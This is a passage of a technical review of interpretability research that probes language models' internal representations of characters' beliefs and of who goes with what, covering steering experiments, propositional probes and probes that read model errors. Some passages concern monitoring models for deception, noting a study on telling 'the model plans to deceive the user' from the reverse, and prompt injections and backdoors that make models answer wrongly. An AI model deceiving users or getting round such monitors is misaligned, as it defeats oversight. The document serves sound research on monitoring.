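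| Direction added | Mistral: saw | Mistral: missed | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: saw | DeepSeek: missed | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| towards "the protagonist believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| towards "the protagonist believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

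The last direction, which comes from the four-way probes, doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs and nearly doubled the share of stories answered correctly in both versions. Random directions had almost no effect. This is the paper's best evidence that the heads affect the model's answers about beliefs.

It is less clear that they do so by representing the protagonist's belief. The direction for that belief, which comes from the only probe that needs the combined feature, did almost nothing in either model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a much stronger signal for the oracle's view may mask it. The direction that worked corresponds to only the last row of the table about Noor, and the two simple features are enough to pick out that row. Steering in that direction might just push the model towards "the protagonist missed the change" or the older state.

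That seems to be most of what happened in DeepSeek. Accuracy on false beliefs rose by 27 points and accuracy on true beliefs fell by 10, but the share answered correctly in both versions barely changed and was slightly lower than with a random direction. The two versions have opposite answers, so a model that gets exactly one right has usually given the same answer to both, regardless of what the protagonist saw. The share with exactly one version right, calculated from these figures, fell from 66% to 35% in Mistral but rose from 46% to 61% in DeepSeek.

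Some of Mistral's improvement also has little to do with beliefs. Steering corrected 33 of its 100 answers about false beliefs, which Zhu and colleagues list. In three of the first eight listed, the model had already named the right belief but given it the wrong letter. For example, it correctly answered that Juan believes his tomatoes are ripe and perfect, but labelled this "b" instead of "a".

Steering carried over to other tasks. Zhu and colleagues used the direction from the belief questions on two other types of BigToM question, which ask what the protagonist will do next and what the protagonist must believe, given an action. In Mistral, false-belief accuracy rose from 30% to 40% on the first type and from 22% to 38% on the second, but true-belief accuracy on the second fell from 91% to 73%. Steering with the same direction also raised false-belief accuracy from 64% to 71% on ToMi,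 an older benchmark with differently constructed stories. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't change, so the direction doesn't simply make the model better at multiple-choice questions.

### Twelve more models

In *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues applied the method to twelve Pythia and Llama-2 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They kept the stories and labels but trained one probe on the residual stream at each layer instead of one on each head. They published an extended version as *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025).

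Probes easily predicted the oracle label in every model, reaching 95% accuracy even in the smallest, which has 70 million parameters. A model that small is unlikely to understand the stories well, which adds to the suspicion that the probe detects something simple, such as whether the statement fits the latest event.

Probe accuracy on the protagonist label increased with model size, reaching around 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B. Bortoletto and colleagues think Llama-2 did better because it was trained on nearly seven times as much text. They report that the best accuracy in the base Llama-2 models grows with the logarithm of model size, but this trend is based on only three models. Fine-tuning to follow instructions made more difference than size, improving accuracy by up to 29 points in Llama-2-7B and 26 in Pythia-6.9B. That was enough to match or beat untuned models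 twice as large. The gain was marginal in Llama-2-70B.

The researchers then repeated the probing with four changes to the text:

- They added ten random tokens to the statement.
- They added a second statement, taken from an unrelated story.
- They specified that the statement was about the end of the story.
- They stated what the protagonist believed at the start.

Accuracy on the oracle label stayed at about 95% or higher. Only the last change improved accuracy on the protagonist label, and the other three generally reduced it. The third was meant to help by making clear that the statement was not about Noor's belief before the swap. So the protagonist's view is much harder to read than the facts when the wording changes. This would be expected if the model computes a belief representation unreliably, but also if the probe is reading a weak by-product of two other features.

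### What the control tasks control for

A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so a probe might memorise its training stories instead of learning a general pattern. Bortoletto and colleagues first checked this by reducing each activation to the 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 directions along which the activations varied most. Probes trained on these smaller vectors usually recovered most of the accuracy. In the 2025 version, they also retrained the probes on randomly shuffled labels as a control. These probes consistently scored at chance, both on full activations and on activations reduced to 100 or 1,000 dimensions. Probes on the Llama-2 models scored clearly higher on the real task than on the control, but Pythia's accuracy was too low for a meaningful comparison.

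They conclude that the probes read structured representations of belief, not spurious correlations. The controls make memorisation unlikely, but they can't rule out a spurious pattern in the stories. Shuffling the labels removes every connection between text and label, including any shortcut the real probe might use, such as the word "not" together with the newer state. No probe could then do better than chance on unseen stories, however it worked. A more useful control would keep the wording pattern but separate it from belief, for example by saying that Noor did not miss the swap, so that "not" appears even though she knows about the change.

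Reducing the number of dimensions doesn't settle the question either. In LLaMA-2-13B, the combination of "Alice" and "not" becomes visible from about the sixth direction, so an apparently useless combination could also remain after a reduction to 100 dimensions.

Oddly, protagonist probes scored below 50% in the early layers. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and report that Zhu and colleagues' code had raised any score below 50% to 50%. But overfitting alone should produce scores near chance. A likely reason for the lower scores is that different versions of the same story were in both the training and the test set. For example, three of Noor's four cases might be in the training set and the fourth in the test set. No weighted sum of the two simple features fits all four cases, so a probe that fits the first three must get the fourth wrong. This overlap would lower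 scores on the protagonist label, so it gives no reason to doubt the high scores in later layers.

### Steering without a probe

Bortoletto and colleagues also steered their models with vectors that they obtained without training a probe. They took pairs of texts containing the same story, one with a positive example of a completion and one with a negative example, and averaged the difference between the two activations:

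v = average of [a(story, positive) − a(story, negative)]

They added this vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream while the model answered. This worked far better than steering with probes. In Llama-2-13B-chat, the share of belief questions answered correctly in both versions rose from 47% to 91%, compared with 59% when steering with probes. For questions that require inferring a belief from an action, the share rose from 31% to 87%.

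They describe the vector as isolating the direction for taking another agent's perspective. But it also improved every model's accuracy when they tested it on stories in which the event changes nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the drink. They take this as evidence that steering does no harm elsewhere. However, these stories don't require tracking a false belief, so at least part of the vector must help with something else.

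The results for the smallest Llama-2 are harder to interpret as better reasoning about beliefs. Before steering, the untuned 7-billion-parameter model scored exactly 44% on true beliefs, on false beliefs and on both together in all three tasks, so it got both versions of each story right or both wrong. This would happen if it always chose the option in the same position and the right option had the same position in both versions. Always choosing the other option would then score 56%, and steering raised the share of stories answered correctly in both versions to 54%. The separate scores were higher, at 66% on true beliefs and 71% on false ones, but the researchers had chosen the steering strength and layer separately for each score, and no single setting produced both.

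Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, examined what such a vector changes inside a model. Steering Gemma-3-4B in the same way raised its accuracy on 1,000 BigToM belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%, still below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. They measured the vector's effects with 45 probes for mental activities, such as questioning or perceiving emotions, trained on short texts written by the same model. Readings for perceiving and valuing emotions rose most, while those for questioning and for narrowing down to one answer fell. They infer that emotional understanding mediates the model's success, but the measurements show only that the emotion readings and accuracy rose together. Still, it would be hard to call a vector with such wide effects a "belief vector".

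### Open and closed doors

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* extends the design to models that process video and text. Its dataset, GridToM, contains 1,296 pairs of short videos and descriptions. In each pair, two agents, shown as coloured triangles, move through a grid with three rooms. In one example, the white agent enters the red room and the yellow agent enters the green one. The white agent then moves to the purple room. If the yellow agent has left its door open, it sees the move and should believe that the white agent is in the purple room. If it has closed the door, it should still believe that the white agent is in the red room.

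The task is hard for models. Given video and text, GPT-4o answered every false-belief question correctly but only 6% of the true-belief ones, so it nearly always answered as if the yellow agent had missed the move. LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 53% on true beliefs and 43% on false ones but got both versions right in under 1% of cases, so it was evidently giving the same answer whether the door was open or closed.

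As in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the researchers trained a linear probe on each attention head of LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL at the last token. Probes on heads from the middle layers to the last predicted the protagonist label well. The signal was more widespread than in the text-only models, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity of the grid world.

The way the examples were built suggests another reason. When the door is open, the probe has to separate a correct statement from an incorrect one about the same video. When it is closed, the positive examples use a video restricted to what the yellow agent can see, with matching text, and the negative examples use the full video. A probe can then succeed by detecting whether part of the scene is hidden, even if the model hasn't worked out from the full scene what the yellow agent could see, which is what attributing a false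 belief requires. The dataset was also small, with 148 samples for training and validation combined, a quarter of them for validation. With so few samples and hundreds of heads to choose from, some of the best scores will partly be due to luck.

Steering along the probes' directions raised the share of questions that LLaVA-NeXT-Video answered correctly in both versions from 0.8% to 22%, and the share for Qwen2-VL from 24% to 31%. These tests used the full video for every question, so here the models had to work out the yellow agent's view themselves. The gain in LLaVA-NeXT-Video suggests that its heads contain something that helps distinguish an open door from a closed one. It is uncertain whether the same directions would work for other mental states. *Video-Only ToM* (2026), which also probes heads one by one, reports that activations combining video and text differ between tasks but are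 consistent within each task.

### Whose belief is it?

The October 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still presents the work of Zhu and colleagues as evidence that the model keeps the two perspectives apart. The experiments do separate two sets of labels, but this alone doesn't show that either set belongs to a particular person.

The coworker who swaps the milk knows that the pitcher contains almond milk, whether or not Noor sees the swap. The labels for the coworker's belief are therefore identical to the oracle labels. A researcher could train a probe on them and report that it detects the coworker's belief with 97.8% accuracy, but it would be the same as the oracle probe.

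Noor's belief differs from the facts, but she is the only character whose knowledge varies, so the model doesn't have to bind "saw the change" to a name. *Think Twice* (2023) also notes that every BigToM story begins with the protagonist's name. A probe for the first character's belief would therefore do as well as a probe for Noor's. The statement at the end is about the pitcher and doesn't mention Noor, so the text up to the last token, where the probe reads, doesn't specify whose belief is at issue.

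GridToM has the same gap. It has two agents, but the false belief is about where one of them is, and the statement names only that agent. ToMi has more characters. In one story, Evelyn leaves the cellar and Owen then moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope. But the text that Zhu and colleagues appended for probing, "Look for the belt in the bathtub," is an action that names no one. A probe can learn that the label depends on whoever left.

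*CARD* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, varies the protagonist more. In some scenarios the protagonist is one of two agents who operate levers, and in others it is a traveller who needs a gate opened. The researchers split 444 scenarios into halves for training and evaluating probes. But they balanced the halves so that all three protagonists appear in both, so the probes are never tested on a new protagonist.

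None of these experiments tests a probe on a story in which two named characters hold different false beliefs about the same object, and none includes a swap test. A probe that detects Noor's belief and one that detects only that somebody missed the change would produce the same results in all of them.

Zhu and colleagues could reply that they never claimed more. They call their work preliminary, and they asked only whether a model represents a view that differs from the facts. In a story with one ignorant character, working out the belief requires only combining the facts with what that character saw, so it would be unfair to fault a model for not using the character's name. Nobody had asked the model about Noor, so if the feature does represent her belief, the model computed it unprompted. That would be useful to anyone who wants to monitor a model without questioning it.

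They could also point out that a by-product should appear wherever the model stores the two simple features. But most heads that predicted the truth of the statement were useless for predicting the protagonist's belief. Heads that did well on one type of question tended to do well on the others, and accuracy on BigToM and on ToMi had a correlation of 0.86 across heads. Zhu and colleagues also traced which words most affected the directions they had found, and these included the description of the change and the sentence about whether the protagonist saw it. Prakash and colleagues provide further support with their BigToM experiments, in which they switched a larger model's answers by copying activations.

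This reply somewhat weakens the charge that the feature is an accident. But the correlation of 0.86 is for the four-way probes, which don't need a combined feature, and many heads could not supply one even as a by-product if they lacked information about what the protagonist saw. The words that mattered are also the ones a probe would need if it detected only whether the statement names the newer state and whether somebody missed the change. The experiments give no evidence about whether the probes would follow Noor's belief in a story with a second mistaken character.

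## Can a probe be built that reads who goes with what?

A linear probe can't detect whether a name and a place carry matching tags, because that requires multiplying two activations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a probe that multiplies them. It outputs statements such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy), which specify both a person and a property. The probe covers plain facts about people, not their beliefs, but a probe for characters' beliefs could start from the same design.

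### From words to propositions

Suppose the text is "Carol lives in Italy. Mark lives in Peru." The *propositional probe* first finds the names and the countries. Feng and colleagues call a list of possible values, such as sixteen countries, a *domain*, and they build one *domain probe* for each. Every value has a vector u, which is the average activation at that word minus the average for the whole domain. At each token, the domain probe compares the activation Z with all of these vectors:

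P(Z) = the value i with the largest uᵢ·Z, if that product exceeds a threshold h; otherwise nothing

The country probe should therefore give "Italy" at the token "Italy" and nothing at "lives". To choose which activations to train it on, Feng and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each activation contributed to the model's answers. They found that the information was mostly at the word itself, in the middle layers, so they used layer 20 of 40.

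The second step scores how well a name and a country match. For activations Z_s and Z_t at two tokens, taken from layer 15, the *binding similarity* is

d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ Z_t

The columns of U are directions that carry binding tags, so UᵀZ gives the coordinates of a token's tag and discards the rest of the activation. S is a diagonal matrix that weights these directions by importance.

The third step is a lookup. For each country, food or job, the algorithm selects the name with the highest score and outputs the pair. The kind of word determines the relation, so a country always gives LivesIn and a job always gives WorksAs.

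A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose there are only two tag directions, with values of 2 and 1 in S, so that S² weights them by 4 and 1. Let the tags have these coordinates:

Carol = (1, 1)

Mark = (−1, 1)

Italy = (2, 1)

Peru = (−1, 1)

The score for Carol and Italy is 4 × 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 9. The other scores are computed the same way.

| | Italy | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Carol | 9 | −3 |
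| Mark | −7 | 5 |

The probe matches Italy with Carol and Peru with Mark, so it outputs LivesIn(Carol, Italy) and LivesIn(Mark, Peru). The second direction adds 1 to every score, so it doesn't affect the matches. If the text used the same words but put Carol in Peru and Mark in Italy, the countries' tags would be swapped, and so would the countries in the output. The probe can therefore pass a swap test, provided the model has tagged the words correctly.

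### Finding the directions that carry the tags

Feng and colleagues found U by measuring how changes in the tags affect the model's answers. They used short texts such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore. Therefore, John lives in", which the model should complete with "Spain".

They first erased the tags. The average difference between the first and second names' activations gives the difference between their tags, as in Feng and Steinhardt's earlier experiments. Shifting each name's activation by half this difference towards the other's gives both names the same tag, at the midpoint of the original two. Once the countries' activations are shifted in the same way, the model can no longer use the tags to match John with Spain. Giving the first pair the second pair's tags would also remove the distinction, but the midpoint worked best.

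They then added a small vector x to a name's activation and a small vector y to its country's. F(x, y) is the probability of the right country, averaged over both names and over twenty texts. If x and y are tags that the model treats as a match, the right pairing begins to return and F rises. If only one of the two words has a new tag, it has nothing to match. For small changes this gives

F(x, y) ≈ F(0, 0) + xᵀHy

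where H contains the mixed second derivatives of F, one for every combination of a number in x and a number in y. This is why Feng and colleagues call their method Hessian-based, after the usual name for a matrix of second derivatives.

With single numbers in place of vectors, F might be 0.5 + 0.1xy. F stays at 0.5 when x is 1 and y is 0, rises to 0.6 when both are 1, and falls to 0.4 when x is 1 and y is −1. The mixed derivative is 0.1. Adding a term in y alone, such as 0.02y, would not change it, so effects that depend on only one of the two words don't influence the result.

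The model's activations have 5,120 numbers, so H is a 5,120-by-5,120 table. The singular value decomposition, H = USVᵀ, splits it into pairs of directions ranked by strength. Feng and colleagues kept the top 50. Strictly, U is for the names and V is for the countries, but the score uses U for both. They hypothesise that the tags of a name and its country are the same at around layer 15 and diverge in later layers.

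The Hessian reflects only changes that affect which country the model gives for which person. It would be simpler to fit a matrix that separates pairs of words that belong together from pairs that don't, but that matrix could use any difference between the two groups, for example that a person's name and country usually appear in the same sentence.

### Two people and six facts

Feng and colleagues tested the probe in a closed world of 60 first names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 jobs. Each text gives each of two people a country, a food and a job, which makes six propositions. The words allow 4,260 different propositions. A separate probe for each would be impractical, but this design needs only 131 word vectors and one set of tag directions.

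They trained the domain probes on texts made from a fixed template. For harder tests, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite the texts as short stories and then translate the stories into Spanish. They studied Tulu-2-13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. For comparison, they asked the model questions such as "What is the occupation of John?" and restricted its answers to the words in the domain.

The table shows the share of texts with all six propositions right and the average overlap. Overlap is the number of propositions in both the output and the answer key, divided by the number in either. If one of the six propositions has the wrong country, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

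| Test texts | All six right: probe | All six right: asking the model | Overlap: probe | Overlap: asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| short stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the probe does about as well as asking the model. That is fair for the overlap, but not for getting a whole story right, where the two methods differ by 38 percentage points in English.

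Much of the probe's failure comes from missing or misidentifying words rather than pairing them wrongly. In the English stories, the domain probes found exactly the right names 99% of the time, countries 92%, jobs 88% and foods 85%. If these errors are independent, all four sets are right in about 68% of stories. The whole probe succeeded in 55%, so it paired the words correctly in roughly four out of five stories where it had found them. The same calculation for Spanish gives about three out of four.

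Feng and colleagues computed the tag directions from names and countries alone, but the same directions also paired people with foods and jobs. The claim that the probe learned only from templates needs qualifying, because they chose the domain probes' thresholds using separate sets of rewritten and Spanish stories.

The Hessian method was essential to these results. When Feng and colleagues replaced its directions with 50 they had found by distributed alignment search, the probe did not get all six propositions right in any of the template texts. The overlap fell to 0.35, close to the 0.33 that a probe would score by assigning every fact to the same person.

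In several settings designed to make the model answer wrongly about a text, the decoded propositions remained much more accurate than the answers.

### Three people and unusual orders

To check that the model uses the 50 directions, Feng and colleagues took texts about three people and, at every layer, swapped only the part of two names' activations that lies along those directions. If the model uses them, it should exchange those two people's countries and leave the third person's unchanged. This worked for every pair, even though the directions came from texts about two people. Random directions failed, however many they used. Directions from distributed alignment search could exchange the countries of the first and second person but not those of the second and third, so the search had apparently fitted the particular tags in its training texts.

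With three people, the probe works less well than the intervention, and its score barely separates the second person from the third. Feng and colleagues suspect that some of the 50 directions have nothing to do with binding. Swapping these directions in the intervention does no harm, but including them in the score adds noise. They acknowledge that the method may be too noisy for more than two people, which would rule out most email threads.

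The score also depends partly on the order in which a text mentions names and countries. The probe did well on most arrangements, including "Alice and Bob live in France and Germany respectively" and texts with a long description between a name and its country. But when a text introduced Alice and Bob together and then gave Bob's country before Alice's, the probe got both countries right in only 44% of texts. Pairing at random would give 25% and pairing by order of mention would give 0%, so the score seems to reflect both order and the real pairing.

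In 78% of the failures, the probe assigned both countries to the same person. When Feng and colleagues required each country to have a different person, accuracy rose to 76%. This requirement is reasonable when no two people share a country, but a similar rule for beliefs would produce errors whenever two characters agree.

### Earlier probes and Chalmers's assessment

Researchers had decoded propositions from language models before. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied two early models, BART and T5, after training them further on descriptions of people pouring and draining coloured liquids from beakers, and on text from a game in which picking up a key may leave a chest empty. They ran a sentence such as "the chest is empty" through the model to get a vector for that proposition. In the text game, a simple classifier then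 combined this vector with the activations at mentions of the chest to classify the proposition as true, false or unknown.

For T5, the probe was fully correct on 76% of beakers and 97% of the game's objects and pairs of objects. Always predicting that nothing changes would score 63% and 74%. The probe got the entire situation right in only 14% of the beaker texts and 54% of the game texts.

The propositions in Li, Nye and Andreas's probe could become true or false as the text went on, unlike those in Feng and colleagues' texts. But the probe was less clearly tied to particular entities. Decoding facts about one game object from mentions of a different object lowered T5's score only from 95% to 93%. For the beakers, though, decoding from the wrong beaker did barely better than always predicting the most common final contents.

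Chalmers objects that standard probes need separate training for each proposition and ignore how propositions are composed of parts. The first objection doesn't fully apply to Li, Nye and Andreas's classifier, which takes the proposition as an input. But someone still has to supply that proposition, while Feng and colleagues' probe assembles its own from the words it detects.

Chalmers thinks their method overcomes these limitations to some extent, but describes it as "highly regimented and far from open-ended". Chalmers argues that the long-term aim should be *thought logging*, which means keeping a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes, including ones that nobody anticipated. A probe with fixed lists of countries and jobs can't find anything outside them. Chalmers suggests that sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into millions of separate features,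 could replace the fixed lists, and that a binding score could then join the features into propositions.

Chalmers raises two further problems. The first is that training a probe requires knowing which propositions are true, which is easy in an invented world and hard elsewhere. The second is that probes of this kind apply to belief-like states and have no obvious extension to goals. The second problem is less serious for characters' beliefs, because "Anna thinks the ball is in the box" is itself a proposition that the model can represent as true in the story. The probe has to decode a more complicated proposition, but it doesn't have to detect a new kind of attitude in the model.

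### What a probe for beliefs would need

For the story about Anna, Ben and the ball, the output should include both Believes(Anna, In(ball, box)) and In(ball, basket). The existing probe can't produce this output.

Who goes with what is a relation between two things, whereas a belief about where an object is involves three: a believer, an object and a place. Suppose Anna thinks the ball is in the box and the key is in the basket, while Ben thinks the ball is in the basket and the key is in the box. Each person is then paired with both places, and so is each object. A list of these pairs would stay the same if Anna and Ben exchanged beliefs.

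The probe would therefore need two scores at every mention of a place, one for finding the matching believer and one for the matching object. The model may well contain the tags needed for both, since in the restaurant stories of Prakash and colleagues, the token "coffee" carries one tag for the character and another for the container. A researcher could look for the two sets of directions by running the Hessian method twice, erasing the believers' tags the first time and the objects' tags the second. The grid of entities and relations that Dai and colleagues found might offer another set of coordinates. Either way, the lookup would have to allow several believers for one mention, to cover sentences such as "Anna and Ben both think the key is in the box."

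The ball also has two conflicting locations. In Feng and colleagues' setup, each person lives in one country, and the word "Italy" is enough to determine the relation. Here, "box" and "basket" are both places that go with the ball. Without a way to tell beliefs from facts, the lookup would output In(ball, box) and In(ball, basket) as if both were true. When a text states outright that something is somebody's belief, a probe can detect this from the word itself, as Steele and colleagues found with colour words. However, the probe may be detecting a trace of the wording that the model doesn't use.

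The hardest beliefs to read are those the text never states. Suppose Ben moves the ball to the basket, and the next sentence reveals that Anna was watching. She should now believe the ball is in the basket. But the activation at "basket" can't contain the fact that Anna was watching, because that comes later in the text. Its tag may point to Ben, who moved the ball. The tag at "box" may still point to Anna, who put it there, and the lookup would then return the wrong belief for her.

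One remedy is to add a rule that updates the belief of anyone who sees a move. Steele and colleagues mention a related approach by Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2023), who improved models' answers by keeping an explicit graph of each character's beliefs. But with such a rule, the probe would compute Anna's belief itself, so its output would no longer be evidence that the model had done so. The alternative is to read from tokens that come after all the relevant information, such as those in a question about Anna. In the restaurant stories, the information about who can see whom was partly in the sentence that states it and partly in the question.

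Any such probe needs testing on each character separately. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 13B could track the false belief of the character who first put an object somewhere, but had trouble with the beliefs of the character who moved it. The model also failed to identify who had first put the object there, and tended to name the other character. A probe tested only on the first character's beliefs could score very well on this model and still fail on the other character's.

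### The nearest attempts

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a propositional probe for characters' beliefs. Three studies from 2026 come close in different respects.

*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a *polar probe* to decode who is related to whom, and how. The probe applies the same learned linear map to each entity's activations. In the mapped space, the distance between two entities shows how closely they are related, and the direction from one to the other shows the type of relation. "The pilot follows the teacher" and "The teacher follows the pilot" should give opposite directions, so the probe is sensitive to who does what.

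The texts end with a list of the entities, such as "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?", and the probe reads the activations there, after the model has processed the whole description. The study did not test beliefs, but a belief probe could use the same method to take account of information about who saw what that appears late in a text. In Llama 3 8B, the probe's distances had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. For types of relation, the correlation was 0.5 to 0.7. The probe did substantially worse on entity names that were not in the training texts. In descriptions of people following or helping each other, its score for relation types fell by more than half when two more people were added.

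In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a monitor could distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model", which involve the same concepts. They trained probes to predict who did the treating in sentences such as "The doctor treated the nurse". At the last token, linear probes were right 98% to 99% of the time when the training sentences included the same pair of people. Probes tested there on a new pair scored below chance (50%), which the researchers attributed to the experimental set-up. At the token for the person in question, probes tested on a new pair scored only 59% to 64%. Linear probes can therefore identify who did what almost perfectly without having learned a rule that carries over to other people.

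The same study tested probes on the *verbalizable workspace*, a small part of the activations that other researchers had proposed for monitoring because it translates readily into words. Even on familiar pairs, these probes scored only 57% to 59%, slightly worse than probes on a random part with the same number of dimensions. A list of the concepts active in the workspace would therefore be a poor guide to who is deceiving whom.

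The closest work in subject is *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026), which decodes the beliefs of each party to a negotiation. One copy of a model processes the dialogue, and the researchers insert its activations from one layer into a second copy, which answers a question about what a negotiator believes. The question specifies the negotiator, so the method does distinguish between people. It also needs no fixed list of words.

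However, its accuracy on beliefs was low, at 25% to 28% for the best layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, depending on the model and the negotiator. Activations from layer 0, which can hold little beyond the words of the dialogue, already gave 21% to 26%. Li, Shi and Deng take the strong results in early layers to mean that models represent mental states there. A simpler explanation is that the second copy recovers the dialogue from these activations and infers the beliefs from it. A rule about who saw what would cause the same problem in a propositional probe, but the problem is harder to avoid when the probe is itself a language model.

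## What does a probe report when the model mixes up who goes with what?

A probe that matches tags depends on the model assigning them correctly. When the model assigns them incorrectly, a probe that faithfully reports the model's internal state is scored as wrong against the story label, but other failures can produce similar errors.

### One wrong mark, several causes

In the original story, the label for Anna's belief is "box". The model may store the wrong pair and represent Anna as believing "basket". It may instead store the right pair but fail to retrieve it when asked. This can easily happen in long lists, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that retrieval by position becomes unreliable. Or the model may store and retrieve the right pair, and the probe may misread it.

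| What goes wrong | The model answers | A faithful probe reports | Mark against the story label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stores the wrong pair. | basket | basket | wrong |
| The model stores the right pair but doesn't retrieve it. | basket | box | right |
| The probe misreads a correct state. | box | box, but this probe reports "basket" | wrong |

A probe scored against the story label is marked wrong both when it correctly reads a mistaken model and when it misreads a correct one. Comparing the probe's output with the model's answer separates these cases, because the output matches the answer only in the first. But the output and the answer also differ when the model fails to retrieve the right pair. In a test story, the label shows which of them is wrong. Someone monitoring a real conversation has no label, so they can't tell from the disagreement alone.

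### What a score of 82% hides

Suppose the model stores the right pair in 90% of stories, and the probe reads the stored pair correctly in 90%, independently of whether the pair is right. If there are only two possible places, the probe matches the story label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

| | Probe reads the stored pair correctly | Probe misreads it |
|---|---|---|
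| Model stored the right pair | 81% of stories, marked right | 9%, marked wrong |
| Model stored the wrong pair | 9%, marked wrong | 1%, marked right |

In half of its apparent errors, the probe correctly reads a wrong pair that the model has stored. In 1% of stories, the model stores the wrong pair but the probe misreads it as the right one, so the answer is scored as correct. A perfect probe would also score 82% if the model stored the right pair in 82% of stories, and so would a probe that misread 18% of stories if the model never made a mistake.

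On the stories where the model is mistaken, this probe scores only 10% against the label, far below guessing, because it accurately reads the model's mistaken bindings. Another probe could ignore those bindings and work out the answer from traces of the words, with 90% accuracy on every kind of story. It would score eight points higher than the faithful probe against the label overall, but match what the model stored only 82% of the time. A researcher who picks the probe or layer with the highest score may therefore pick one that tracks the story rather than the model.

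The assumption that the model's and the probe's errors are independent also matters, since a confusing story is likely to cause trouble for both. If the probe misread the model's belief in exactly those stories where the model was mistaken, the errors would cancel out and the probe would score 100%, despite misreading every mistaken belief. If the errors never overlapped, it would score 80%.

### Reading the model when it is wrong

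The obvious remedy is to look at the model's errors separately. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) does this for plain noun-task pairs. Each text lists eight nouns, each followed by an action word that is its "task", then 64 random tokens and a question about one noun's task. The model's answer is whichever of 25 action words it scores highest. The pairs are random, so the model can't have learned them in training.

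The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the right action from the model's activations at the last token. They used a third of the texts for training, a third to choose the layer and a third for testing, and ran this three times on each of 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Two models made too few errors to measure. On the errors of the other 14, the probe was right about 32% of the time, 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight listed actions (95% interval for the margin: 10.1 to 29.6 points). A probe that only read the model's coming answer would score zero on these texts. The researchers call an error a *legible failure* when the right pair can still be read from the activations.

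| Model | Model's answer right | Probe right when the model is wrong | Probe right when the question varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 54% | 65% | 75% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26% | 64% | 71% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 69% | 52% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 28% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 27% | 14% | 21% |
| Pythia-410M | 11% | 8% | 11% |

The last column comes from a control for shortcuts. The researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each of its eight nouns. A probe that only detects which actions occur in the text, or which came last, would be right one time in eight. The probes beat that rate in every model except Pythia-410M, by 0.371 on average, so they read something specific to the noun in the question.

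This control covers all the texts. On those the model answers correctly, a probe could pass by reading the answer the model is about to give. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model are both right about 98% of the time, so the control adds little. It is much more informative in Pythia-1.4B, where the probe is right far more often than the model.

A probe can therefore score higher than the model's own answers, but a faithful probe will still be wrong wherever the model stored the wrong pair. On average, the probe failed on about two thirds of the cases the model got wrong, and it's unclear why. The model may have stored the wrong pair or no usable pair, or the probe may have missed a correctly stored one.

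### How "stored" is the right pair?

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, warn against reading too much into errors where a probe can still recover the right answer. In their counterexample, the right answer is A or B, equally often. The model always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −2 when the answer is A and −1 when the answer is B, so it always answers A. A probe can be right on every error, but so can anyone who sees the two scores, because B scores −1 only when B is the right answer. The information is present in the model's output scores and is lost only when the model picks the higher one.

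So when a probe contradicts the model's answer, the model may still have given the probe's answer substantial probability. In one set of 272 errors by Pythia-1.4B on lists of six pairs, the probe was right 225 times. In 78 of those 225 cases, the model gave the right action at least a one-in-six chance among the six listed.

The researchers also tested directly whether the last layer's activations contain information that the output scores lack. On 193 errors, a classifier trained on the activations was right 14% of the time and one trained on the scores was right 18% of the time, with no clear difference in how well their probabilities fitted. Guessing among six listed actions would be right 17% of the time, so neither classifier worked well enough to answer the question. The test used new wordings and only 20 training examples per action, which may explain why the classifiers did so much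 worse than the probes in the table above.

The propositional probe of Feng and colleagues showed a similar gap when prompt injections, backdoors or gender bias led the model to answer wrongly.

### Catching and correcting the errors

If the probe is often right when the model is wrong, their disagreement should be a warning sign. Ravulapalli and colleagues turn this into a score for each answer:

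c = the probe's confidence if it agrees with the answer, and minus that confidence if it doesn't

The chance that c is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one measures how well c separates the two. Averaged over the 16 models, this chance was 0.079 higher for c than for the model's own confidence. The probe's confidence without the sign gave almost no improvement. The gain of c over entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities, was only 0.025, and the interval included zero. Entropy requires no probe, so the practical case for the detector is still weak.

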